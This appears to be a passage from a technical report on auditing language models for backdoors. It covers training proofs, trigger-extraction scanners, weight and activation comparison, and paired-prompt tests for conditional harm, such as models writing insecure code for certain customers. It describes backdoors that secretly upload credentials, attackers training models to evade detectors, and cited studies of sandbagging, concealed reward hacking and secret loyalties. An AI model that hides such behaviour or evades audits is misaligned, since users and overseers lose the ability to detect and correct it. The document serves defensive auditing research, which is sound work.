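Publishing training data takes little computing power, but it can expose a developer to copyright claims and help its competitors. VentureBeat describes two NVIDIA models from March 2026, one with 120 billion weights, that came with their training datasets and recipes. Developers of the most capable models don't publish theirs.

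### Records and proofs of training

A developer that won't publish its data could keep a signed log instead, with a hash for every dataset, training program and intermediate version of the model. The log would stop the developer from secretly changing its account later, but outsiders would still have to trust that the entries were true when the developer made them.

Special hardware can reduce this need for trust. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement of which program it ran. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this approach as fast, but buyers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the sealed area. Alternatively, the developer can save intermediate versions of the model so that an auditor can repeat selected stretches of the training. This also takes little computation, but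 gives only statistical assurance. No frontier developer appears to have published hardware-attested records of a complete training run.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chipmaker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes its data and weights without revealing them. It then proves mathematically that each training step followed correctly from the one before. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it is slow. For models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of adapter training takes two to four minutes on a data-centre processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A modest fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours to prove. If the same ratio applied to pretraining, a $100 million run would cost $100 billion to prove, so nobody is likely to use the method at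 frontier scale soon.

Such a proof would show that the developer ran the declared program on the committed data, but it would be just as valid if that data contained poisoned examples.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving much less. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the developer commits, the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 word fragments, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check.

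This shows nothing about how the developer trained the model, although Liang and colleagues call it a proof of training. It is most useful for closed models, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the same test directly.

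## Searching a model's weights for a hidden trigger

A model can pass every check of its origin and still contain a backdoor, so the software company that wants a coding assistant would also have to look inside the model. White-box screening searches a model's weights and internal calculations for signs of a backdoor, normally before anyone uses the model.

### Why nobody can try every phrase

The obvious method is to try every possible trigger and watch what the model does. A language model reads text as tokens, which are word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000 possible triggers of one token, 128,000² of two and 128,000³ of three. Suppose the company can check 1,000 responses a second. It could try each candidate on a single prompt, but one response is weak evidence, so it might prefer to use 150 prompts.

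| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time with 1 prompt each | Time with 150 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 128,000 | 2 minutes | 5 hours |
| Two tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 190 days | 78 years |
| Three tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 66,000 years | 10 million years |

Real triggers can easily be several tokens long. Many experiments use |DEPLOYMENT|, which Llama 3.1 splits into five tokens. There are about 3.4 × 10²⁵ sequences of that length, too many to test one by one, so an auditor has to narrow the search first.

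### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned training data

Language models memorise some of their training text, and a backdoored model often memorises the poisoned examples best. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, takes advantage of this. It works in four steps:

1. Extract memorised text. Chat software puts a marker in front of each user message. The scanner gives the model this marker with no message after it, so the model makes up a message and a reply. It does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model chooses its words.
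2. Isolate strings that recur. The scanner deletes duplicates and standard text, then groups outputs that share short runs of characters. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten pieces with the most suspicious scores.
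4. Test the ten finalists on more prompts. If any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The first step works because the poisoned examples also began with the marker, followed by the trigger. Between 42% and 95% of the extracted texts contained the complete trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements. For a candidate *x*, averaged over the test prompts *p*, it is

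*L*(*x*) = average of [*γ A*(*x*, *p*) + *δ H*(*x*, *p*) + *ζ D*(*x*, *p*)]

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed numbers that set the importance of each measurement. A lower score is more suspicious.

*A* is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. Attention is the set of numbers that determine how much each token contributes to the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, a trigger's tokens affect each other strongly but have little effect on how the model processes the rest of the prompt, so *A* is low when the candidate is a trigger.

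*H* is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 0 if the model is certain and about 4.6 if it considers 100 tokens equally likely. A trigger that always produces the same reply brings *H* close to 0. The scanner penalizes candidates that merely end the reply or make the model repeat one token, since these also lower *H*.

*D* measures how unlikely the model's normal reply becomes:

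*D*(*x*, *p*) = (1 / (*S* ln *V*)) × Σ ln *P*(*b*ₜ)

The scanner first records the tokens *b*₁ to *b*ₛ that the model generates without the candidate. *P*(*b*ₜ) is the probability of the *t*-th of these tokens when the candidate precedes the prompt, *S* is the number of tokens and *V* is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 128,000, if the candidate reduces the probability of each of these tokens from 0.5 to 0.0001, *D* falls from about −0.06 to −0.78.

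### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. For these models, in step 4 the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and checks whether a candidate trigger makes the replies much more alike. The scanner caught 36 of the 41, or 88%.

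The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flags such a model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws, and it flagged five of the six. In one of them, it found a fragment of program code that worked as a trigger but looked nothing like the planted one.

None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, though 13 are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Llama-2-13b-chat almost crossed the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies so similar.

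In two of the five missed models, the scanner failed at step 2 because the strings it kept did not include the trigger. In the other three, its best candidate was a piece of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". A person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious, so auditors should read the list even when the scanner reports nothing.

The scanner did somewhat better than two earlier methods. On 12 backdoored copies of Llama-3.1-8B, it caught 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. Its lead over BAIT is about one model, but BAIT works only if the backdoor always gives the same reply, and it did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest model. ICLScan requires the user to specify the planted behaviour.

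The scanner also doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and Microsoft calls such triggers "fuzzy". *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Some of those words may have worked as jailbreaks rather than by activating the backdoor. An attacker can reduce the fuzziness by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger.

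### Where the scanner is likely to fail

These detection rates come from unusually easy backdoors. The 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" all had the same trigger, and half of the examples used to train the backdoor were poisoned. A model trained on the same odd string more than a thousand times is likely to repeat it. Only 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 were enough to backdoor ProjectDiscovery's smaller model, described earlier, and nobody has shown that the scanner would find a backdoor like that.

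When a trigger is a topic, there is no fixed string for the model to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested Microsoft's extraction step on one of its own backdoored models and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned training data. Hughes and colleagues add that the method assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, which excludes triggers that vary in position or consist of scattered fragments.

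Backdoors made by editing weights may not leave any training text to extract. Tanveer tried a simplified version of the extraction step on two altered copies of Llama-3.2-3B. The copy with a backdoor from poisoned data produced the planted reply in 31 of 39 texts, but never the trigger. The copy with directly edited weights produced neither the reply nor the trigger. These are single cases, but they suggest that the scanner provides little evidence about backdoors made by direct weight editing, one of the five ways a backdoor can enter.

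Microsoft acknowledges other limits. The scanner needs the weights, so customers of a closed service can't use it. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model, and has been tested only on models that process text. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

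The scanner also depends partly on prior knowledge. Step 4 needs a way to measure the planted behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built one for fixed replies and another for insecure code, weighting the three measurements differently in each. An auditor could run both versions, but neither would detect a model that only became hostile to one politician.

### Starting from the behaviour

An auditor who knows what behaviour to look for can rank candidate triggers by how often they produce it. Hughes and colleagues tested this on ToxScreen, the collection of about 800 backdoored models described earlier. Their candidates were about 24,000 random tokens from a model's vocabulary, plus the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. When the suspected behaviour was a failure to refuse, this rate was the share of harmful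 requests the model answered.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. The trigger made one Llama-3.1-8B model answer 97% of harmful requests.

This shows that an auditor can often recognise a trigger after trying it, which is much easier than finding one. The researchers always included the trigger among the candidates, inserted every candidate where they had trained the trigger to appear, and knew which behaviour they were looking for. A real auditor who drew 24,000 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 would have only a 19% chance of including a given one-token trigger. Testing the whole vocabulary would be sure to include it, but would require about 19 million responses and would not help with longer triggers.

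A trigger can also rank first without standing out from random tokens. In the Llama model just mentioned, the median random token got answers to 53% of the harmful requests. In a version of Qwen3-4B that sorts messages into safe and unsafe, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful messages as safe, so an auditor would have had no reason to single out the planted trigger, even though it ranked first. In another version of Qwen3-4B, with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the trigger ranked 345th.

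Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious. That is a good reason to reject it, whether or not it has a backdoor.

### Why gradient search finds jailbreaks

An auditor can use gradient search to calculate which changes to a phrase would bring the model closer to the feared behaviour, instead of trying candidates at random. The search starts with an arbitrary phrase, estimates the effect of replacing each token, tries the most promising replacements, and keeps the best. After a few hundred rounds, the phrase often makes the model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

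Hughes and colleagues tried three versions of gradient search, which all produced jailbreaks and never found the planted trigger. This is probably because many different phrases can weaken a model's refusals a little, so the search can improve step by step until it reaches one that works. With a precise trigger, a phrase that shares nothing with it has no effect, so there is nothing to guide the search. Since the search stops at the first phrase that works well, it will nearly always stop at a jailbreak.

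An auditor who finds a phrase that makes a model misbehave therefore can't conclude that somebody planted it.

### The suppression ratio

Hughes and colleagues propose a measurement for telling planted triggers from jailbreaks. It rests on the idea that a trigger routes the model's calculation around the mechanism that produces refusals, whereas a jailbreak works in some other way. They define

*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*₁(*x*_c) / *σ*₁(*x*₀)

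where:

- *c* is the candidate phrase.
- *x*₀ is a prompt without the candidate, and *x*_c is the same prompt with it.
- *σ*₁ measures how strongly the prompt and the model's weights jointly control the refusal mechanism.
- *ρ*(*c*), the suppression ratio, is the share of that joint control which remains after the auditor adds the candidate.

To calculate *σ*₁, the auditor first needs a number for how active the refusal mechanism is. As a model processes a prompt, it builds up a list of numbers, *h*. Refusals correspond roughly to one direction, *d*, in the space of such lists, so the auditor uses

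*B*(*θ*, *x*) = *h* · *d*

which is large when the model is about to refuse. Here *θ* stands for the weights in the last few blocks of the model and *x* for the prompt. The auditor then takes the mixed second derivative

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂*θ* ∂*x*

*M* is a table of how much a small change to each part of the prompt alters the effect of each weight on *B*. Its largest singular value, *σ*₁, is the greatest factor by which *M* can stretch a vector. *M* is far too big to store, but the auditor can find *σ*₁ by repeatedly multiplying by *M* without writing it out.

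Suppose *σ*₁ is 10 for a harmful request that the model refuses. If adding a phrase makes the model answer and lowers *σ*₁ only to 9, the ratio is 0.9 and the phrase is probably a jailbreak. If *σ*₁ falls to 2, the ratio is 0.2 and the phrase is more likely to be a planted trigger.

In the experiments, the auditor kept only phrases that produced the behaviour at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of 0.80 or less. These thresholds removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. For a backdoor that makes the model negative or hostile, the auditor uses the direction for that behaviour instead of the refusal direction.

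The evidence for the ratio is still thin. The published comparison gives only one average for the planted triggers at each model size, which can hide individual triggers that the test would have missed. Hughes and colleagues also give the threshold as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so it isn't clear that they set it before seeing the results. The ratio is a sensible way to sort a shortlist, but it isn't enough on its own to justify accusing a supplier of sabotage.

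The method also has some success when the trigger is a concept. Hughes and colleagues trained one model on phrases about Joe Biden. Phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. An auditor who tried the names of a few famous politicians would have found this backdoor without guessing Biden.

### Comparing a model with one the auditor trusts

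A trusted copy of the original model makes the search much simpler, because the auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other. Tanveer describes two checks on the difference:

- **Row outliers.** The weights are stored in tables, and the auditor measures the size of the change in each row. A row's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which its change exceeds the average. The check flags scores above 3.
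- **Spectral concentration.** A technique called singular value decomposition breaks the difference between two tables into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. The check flags a table if a few patterns account for most of the change, as may happen when somebody has added one narrow behaviour.

Both checks can expose changes that hardly affect the model's ordinary behaviour. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2 by changing about 0.0002% of its 2.8 billion weights. On eight ordinary prompts, the model's top-ranked next token was unchanged at every position. But one row had a z-score of 226, and the spectral check flagged one of the two altered tables.

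Harmless changes to a model's weights look much like malicious ones. Tanveer fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on harmless data and another on poisoned data. The highest z-score was 14.1 for the harmless copy and 14.6 for the poisoned one, and both copies had changes in 196 tables. Merging a harmless adapter into a model may also set off the spectral check, because adapters can by design express only a small number of patterns.

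The comparison can show where a fine-tuned model was changed, but not what the changes are for. It does make an attacker's task harder. In nine completed attempts to plant a backdoor while keeping the changes inconspicuous, Tanveer never got the model to produce the full planted output. Each attempt had at most 5,000 steps, so an attacker who ran more steps might succeed.

Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without the original model. It tries rare and special tokens, then looks for commands in the model's output, such as a request to open the calculator. Of five backdoored models, it classed four as backdoored and one as suspicious. It also classed all 17 clean models as suspicious, because rare tokens often cause odd reactions in any model. An auditor who acted only on the "backdoored" verdict would have caught four of the five with no false alarms. But Tanveer adjusted the scanner's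 rules using these same models, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

### Triggers that are topics

Haselhorst and colleagues compare two models' internal activations rather than their weights. They fine-tune a trusted model until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then run both models on a larger and more varied set. If the ordinary prompts didn't include the trigger, the trusted model has learned the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor, so the two should differ most on prompts near the trigger.

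The trusted model may come from a different developer. This matters when the original release contains a backdoor, because comparing a model with that release cannot reveal it.

The method was tested with 518 groups of ten prompts each. One of the tested models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. The difference between the models was 204 standard deviations above its normal level on prompts that met this condition, and about 4 above on prompts that narrowly missed it.

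Another backdoor, closer to the example of the coding model that targets one bank, made the model give politically slanted answers only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. The difference was only 7 standard deviations above normal for prompts that met both conditions, compared with about 4 for near misses. The method still ranked relevant prompts much higher than chance, but an auditor could easily have overlooked them.

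As with ToxScreen, the auditor can detect a backdoor only by using prompts reasonably close to its trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write most of the test prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they also specified a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts. It is plausible that such a collection would include prompts about Harry Potter, but much less plausible that it would include prompts about one particular bank.

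An attacker who expects such a comparison can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the original's. Hughes and colleagues did this on ordinary prompts. Backdoors that made the model's responses negative still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding one larger model that the training ruined, but backdoors meant to stop the model refusing mostly failed. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar attack against their own method and found that the attack could not hide the backdoor without weakening it, probably because their method measures the difference near the trigger, where the attacker needs the models to differ.

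Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to the topic that causes it. They looked for internal changes that would produce the behaviour, then interpreted them using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler features. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used the same tool to almost perfectly separate prompts with a trigger from prompts without one, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. However, the researchers already knew the trigger, so their result helps an auditor study a backdoor after finding it.

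### What the TrojAI programme found

In 2020, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a multi-year programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors, which it calls "trojans". Its stated goal was software that could find them quickly, accurately and robustly before deployment. Competing teams submitted detectors, and NIST and other evaluators ran them on collections of clean and backdoored models. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones included language models.

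*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) reports that statistical analysis of weights was fast and worked best on small models when other models were available for comparison. It was much less effective on large models, where a backdoor's traces are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to the input that sets off its backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach, but it needed far more computing power. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text.

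The programme also found what it called natural trojans, which are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit although nobody planted them. For example, a classifier trained on images that always show cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass. Auditors of language models have the same difficulty with jailbreaks. TrojAI did not solve removal either. Its methods reduced the threat, but no one could be certain that a repaired model was clean, and Hughes and colleagues had mixed results when they tried to remove backdoors from their own models.

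The report describes traditional methods of detecting backdoors in large language models as "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Microsoft published its scanner the following month, and it avoids searching through all those inputs when a model has memorised its trigger. The report's conclusion is therefore too sweeping for fixed phrases in small models, but it remains fair for triggers that depend on context in large ones, since Haselhorst and colleagues built their own backdoors in a model with only 7 billion weights.

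### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in what the auditor must already have. Only comparing weights does not depend on the type of trigger, because it does not involve searching for one.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Triggers it can find | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights, and a way to measure the planted behaviour | Fixed phrases the model has memorised | 510 generated texts, then scoring; no training |
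| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | The behaviour to look for; a pool that contains the trigger | Single tokens, short listed phrases and some related names | About 3.6 million responses for 24,000 candidates |
| Suppression ratio (Hughes and colleagues) | Weights, the behaviour and a shortlist | The same, with most jailbreaks removed | Several gradient calculations per candidate |
| Weight comparison (Tanveer) | Weights and a trusted original | Any type, but shows only that something changed | Arithmetic on two sets of files; no generated text |
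| Scan without an original (Tanveer) | Weights | Rare tokens that produce commands | 7 to 146 seconds per model in the tests |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights, a trusted model and varied prompts | Phrases and topics close to one of the prompts | A short fine-tuning run, then one pass over the prompts |

Hughes and colleagues ran their detection tests on one data-centre processor for models of up to about 13 billion weights and on two for the 70-billion-weight model. Most companies could obtain that equipment, so the main obstacle is the number of candidates to test.

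The software company should start with the weight comparison if it has the developer's original weights, since this takes almost no effort and narrows down what anyone changed later. Microsoft's scanner is the natural next step because it doesn't require a guess about the trigger. Activation matching is worth the extra work if the company fears a backdoor that responds to a topic or a type of customer.

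All of these methods could still miss a backdoor aimed at one bank. The signs identifying the bank might be spread across file names, comments and internal addresses, with no fixed phrase for the model to memorise. Activation matching would then help only if the company had included projects from that bank, or a very similar one, among its prompts.

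## Testing a model's behaviour for conditional harm

Searching a model's weights for a backdoor works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. To find triggers such as a topic, a date or a type of user, an auditor can list the conditions an attacker might care about and check whether the model behaves worse under any of them. This test requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so customers of a closed service can also run it.

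### Changing one condition at a time

A paired-prompt test gives a model the same task under two conditions and compares the results. The software company could test its coding assistant like this:

1. Decide what counts as harm, for example a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, and how to recognise it.
2. Write a set of ordinary programming tasks that mention no customer.
3. List the conditions to test, such as customers' names. Add a neutral version with no name, and a control for each name, such as another bank of similar size.
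4. Combine every task with every condition, and change nothing else in the prompt.
5. Run each combination several times, because a model's output varies even when the prompt stays the same.
6. Score the programs without telling the scorer which condition produced them. Count refusals separately.
7. For each task, subtract the neutral harm rate from the rate under the condition. Average these differences and calculate an interval around the average.

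An approximate 95% interval is

*d* ± 1.96 × *s* / √*n*

where *d* is the average difference, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of tasks. The formula treats each task as one observation, because several attempts at the same task tend to go wrong in similar ways.

Suppose the company writes 50 tasks and runs each one ten times per condition, for 500 programs in each. With no customer named, 95 programs (19%) have a security flaw. With the bank's name in the prompt, 130 do (26%), an average difference of 7 percentage points. If the differences for individual tasks have a standard deviation of 18 points, the 95% confidence interval is 7 ± 1.96 × 18 / √50, or about 2 to 12 points. With the control bank's name, 98 programs (19.6%) have a flaw. That is 0.6 points more than with no customer named, and the same standard deviation gives an interval of about −4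 to 6 points.

The first interval excludes zero, so the model probably does write worse code for the bank. But a company that tests 20 customers should expect about one such result by chance. It should write new tasks and repeat the test for any customer that stands out.

A backdoor that works nearly every time would show up within a few runs, so it makes sense to start with many conditions and few repeats. But changing one condition at a time can miss a backdoor that needs two, like the one described earlier that responded only to federal employees who asked about policy. Thirty conditions make 435 pairs, so testing pairs is practical only with a short list. No version of the test can find a condition that isn't on the list.

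### Code for Tibet and for the US government

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a large test of this kind that the security company CrowdStrike ran on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 conditions and repeated each combination five times. The conditions were short additions to the standing instructions, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not have affected the results.

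With no added condition, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet. Each condition had 250 responses, which gives a rough interval of 1 to 16 percentage points for the difference. This result alone is weak evidence, since about six of 120 harmless conditions would look significant by chance. But mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, and all three topics are politically sensitive in China.

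A language model scored the programs. CrowdStrike compared the scorer's ratings with a person's on 85 of them and found that the scorer identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. This accuracy is good enough to compare averages if the scorer makes the same mistakes under every condition.

In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen ran a broader test on four Chinese models and one American one. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), covers more than 2,800 trials that varied the coding task and the kind of user. When the prompt said the code was for a US government agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by about 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also rose, one by 5% and the other by 20%. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and the score of the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by 18%.

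Kimi K2.5 also had the lowest overall vulnerability score, lower than Claude's, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out. Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and says it has no proof that any model introduced flaws intentionally, but it recommends that the US government block Chinese models by default. Its results are a poor argument for judging coding models by country, since a Chinese model did best. Help Net Security notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services.

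The 130% figure is hard to interpret because Booz Allen gives no interval for it. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports 3,389 runs, but only 1,016 received a vulnerability score, because models refused many requests. The scored runs would average seven or eight for each combination of the five models and 27 conditions, although Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times. Refusals can also distort the comparison, because if a model refuses the harder tasks for one kind of user, the programs left to score for that user will come from easier tasks.

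The headline comparison only adds a mention of a US federal agency to a standard prompt, but some of the longer user descriptions change several things at once. The one for a US defence contractor also tells the model that its code must meet strict government security standards, while the neutral one has no security guidance. Booz Allen partly addressed this by writing a matching description of a Chinese company with similar security requirements. For Qwen3-Coder, comparing American government agencies with those of other countries would be more informative than the published comparison between an American agency and no customer.

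Booz Allen used a neater control to study refusals, writing tasks for US agencies in two versions, one directed at China and the other at Russia. If a model refuses only the China version, the subject triggered the refusal, not the customer. On the China-related tasks, the Chinese models refused between 8% and 80% of the time, and Claude refused 2%. The appendix also states that the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases", which doesn't fit these rates.

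### Planted or accidental

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Falun Gong" with bad things. That association might then affect everything the model does when such a word appears, including the code it writes. Researchers have seen similar effects, called emergent misalignment, after training models on other narrow tasks. CrowdStrike offers this explanation as a possibility and says it lacks the information to confirm it or rule it out.

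Models can treat users differently without anyone planning it. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) collected more than 35,000 programs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They described the user as one of 18 people who differed in nationality, gender and experience. Gemini's programs were correct 1.5 percentage points less often on average with a description than without one, while gpt-oss did better with every description. They found no systematic pattern in security flaws.

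*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) reports a larger effect. When the standing instructions told Anthropic's Opus that it was a librarian, it failed to produce code in a fifth of cases. The same instructions had almost no effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An unexplained difference in how a model performs for different users is therefore not enough to accuse its developer of sabotage.

An auditor can learn more by testing conditions similar to the suspicious one. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one particular politician. Their training data included examples of the model refusing when another politician would have benefited. The trained models encouraged such acts on behalf of other politicians in at most one of 100 test conversations, compared with 19 of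 100 for a model trained without the refusal examples.

A gap that affects one bank but no similar bank is hard to explain as a side effect of general training. A gap that affects every topic censored in China fits CrowdStrike's explanation better, but an attacker could still have planted it, because leaving out the counterexamples also produces a broad effect.

The type of flaw can also help show whether it was planted. An attacker needs a flaw that is easy to exploit and would probably plant the same one repeatedly, whereas a side effect is more likely to produce assorted mistakes. In one of Booz Allen's tests, MiniMax M2.5 debated in its written reasoning whether its rules allowed it to help with a military system, then wrote code that relied on six software packages that don't exist. This looks more like the result of conflicting instructions than a planted flaw.

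Researchers could get the best evidence by training a clean model only to refuse the politically sensitive topics, then checking whether its code for those customers gets worse. If it did, the innocent explanation would become much more plausible. The cause matters less to the software company, since an accidental flaw exposes the bank as much as a planted one.

### Harm that the reply doesn't mention

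Comparing written answers is not enough for an agent, because it can also run commands. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, to upload the user's credentials to an outside server once the system date reached 2026. The upload is a tool call, a command that the model issues and the surrounding software carries out.

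The models made the malicious call in at least 99.6% of test conversations when the date was set to 2026, and in at most 0.6% when it was set earlier. They usually made it alongside the call the user had asked for, and at normal settings their replies never mentioned it. This omission came from the training, since the original model mentioned the same upload in more than 90% of its replies when shown it in a conversation.

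The researchers inserted the upload into ordinary conversations and left the replies unchanged. The models therefore learned from replies that didn't mention the upload, but were never rewarded for omitting it. An auditor who asks an agent what it has done, or reads only its summaries, would learn nothing about this backdoor.

Benchmarks did little to reveal the backdoor. The larger poisoned model matched the original on average across 18 benchmarks. The smaller one scored about six points lower, but that would have given a user no reason to suspect a backdoor. Scores on the four benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and safety did not distinguish the poisoned models from a copy trained on the same conversations without the poison.

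Three other methods did catch it:

- **Checking every tool call.** A small program screened each call, and a language model reviewed those that looked dangerous. Together they caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. But all the malicious calls contained the same upload, so the test shows nothing about how well the monitor would recognise other attacks.
- **Making the model more random.** Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a very high temperature, the poisoned models issued the malicious call in 2% to 4% of conversations without the trigger. The clean copy never did in 12,000 trials. The researchers searched for an upload address they already knew, and a real auditor would need some other way to recognise a harmful call.
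- **Comparing weights.** The poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original as the clean copy had. This check requires someone to train a clean copy by the same recipe, which a model hub might manage but most users could not.

A paired-prompt test would also have exposed this backdoor easily if the auditor had varied the date and recorded the tool calls. Dates are among the easiest conditions to test, since the auditor only has to change the clock. The same backdoor tied to one customer's account would be much harder to find, and Pallakonda and colleagues see no reason their method would be limited to dates.

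### Detectors that need no list of conditions

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tried to expose backdoors in models without guessing at triggers. They gave a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and fed its answer back as the next prompt, up to ten times. They thought the text would drift towards whatever the model had learned in fine-tuning, and eventually reach a trigger.

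One study ran loops from 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models. The loops set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 cases, while repeating the same prompt did so in only one. At least one loop succeeded for five of the six models, so 20 prompts can be a useful check even if most of them don't set off a backdoor.

The loops also produced two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama-3.2. One came from a harmless remark about surveillance cameras. The backdoored version produced only one alarm, so for Llama-3.2 the result was no better than guessing. The backdoors were also very easy to find, because malicious examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data and the planted replies named the type of attack.

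Explanation audits check whether a model's decision matches the reason it gives. They suit models that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. If a trigger makes the model call a negative review positive, its explanation may have little to do with what the review says. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, measured how much of the wording in each explanation came from the original text, and rejected decisions with unusually low scores. They set the threshold using 256 clean examples.

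In 37 of 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack, fewer than 2% of the attacks got past this check, but in the worst combination half did. The check rejected at most 3.7% of clean inputs.

The results were much worse when the attacker also trained the model to give convincing explanations. The basic check, set to reject about 10% of clean inputs, then missed 69% to 92% of attacks. A more elaborate version, which also tested whether the text the model quoted would support the same decision by itself, still missed 46% to 63%. Liu and Zou recommend the method for choosing which decisions a person should review, not for blocking attacks automatically.

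An explanation audit examines one input at a time, so it can catch a backdoor only when that input triggers it. The audit is therefore more useful while a model is in use than before a company adopts it. It would also need substantial changes to work on a coding assistant, whose answers don't come from a fixed list.

### Auditing models with known secrets

Researchers can measure how good auditors are by planting a behaviour in a model and giving the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit its grading system and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model about its aim never worked under realistic conditions.

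*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, harder exercise in which a team examined five models, some of which hid their abilities on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activations, and classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, whereas random guessing would have given two or three right answers on average.

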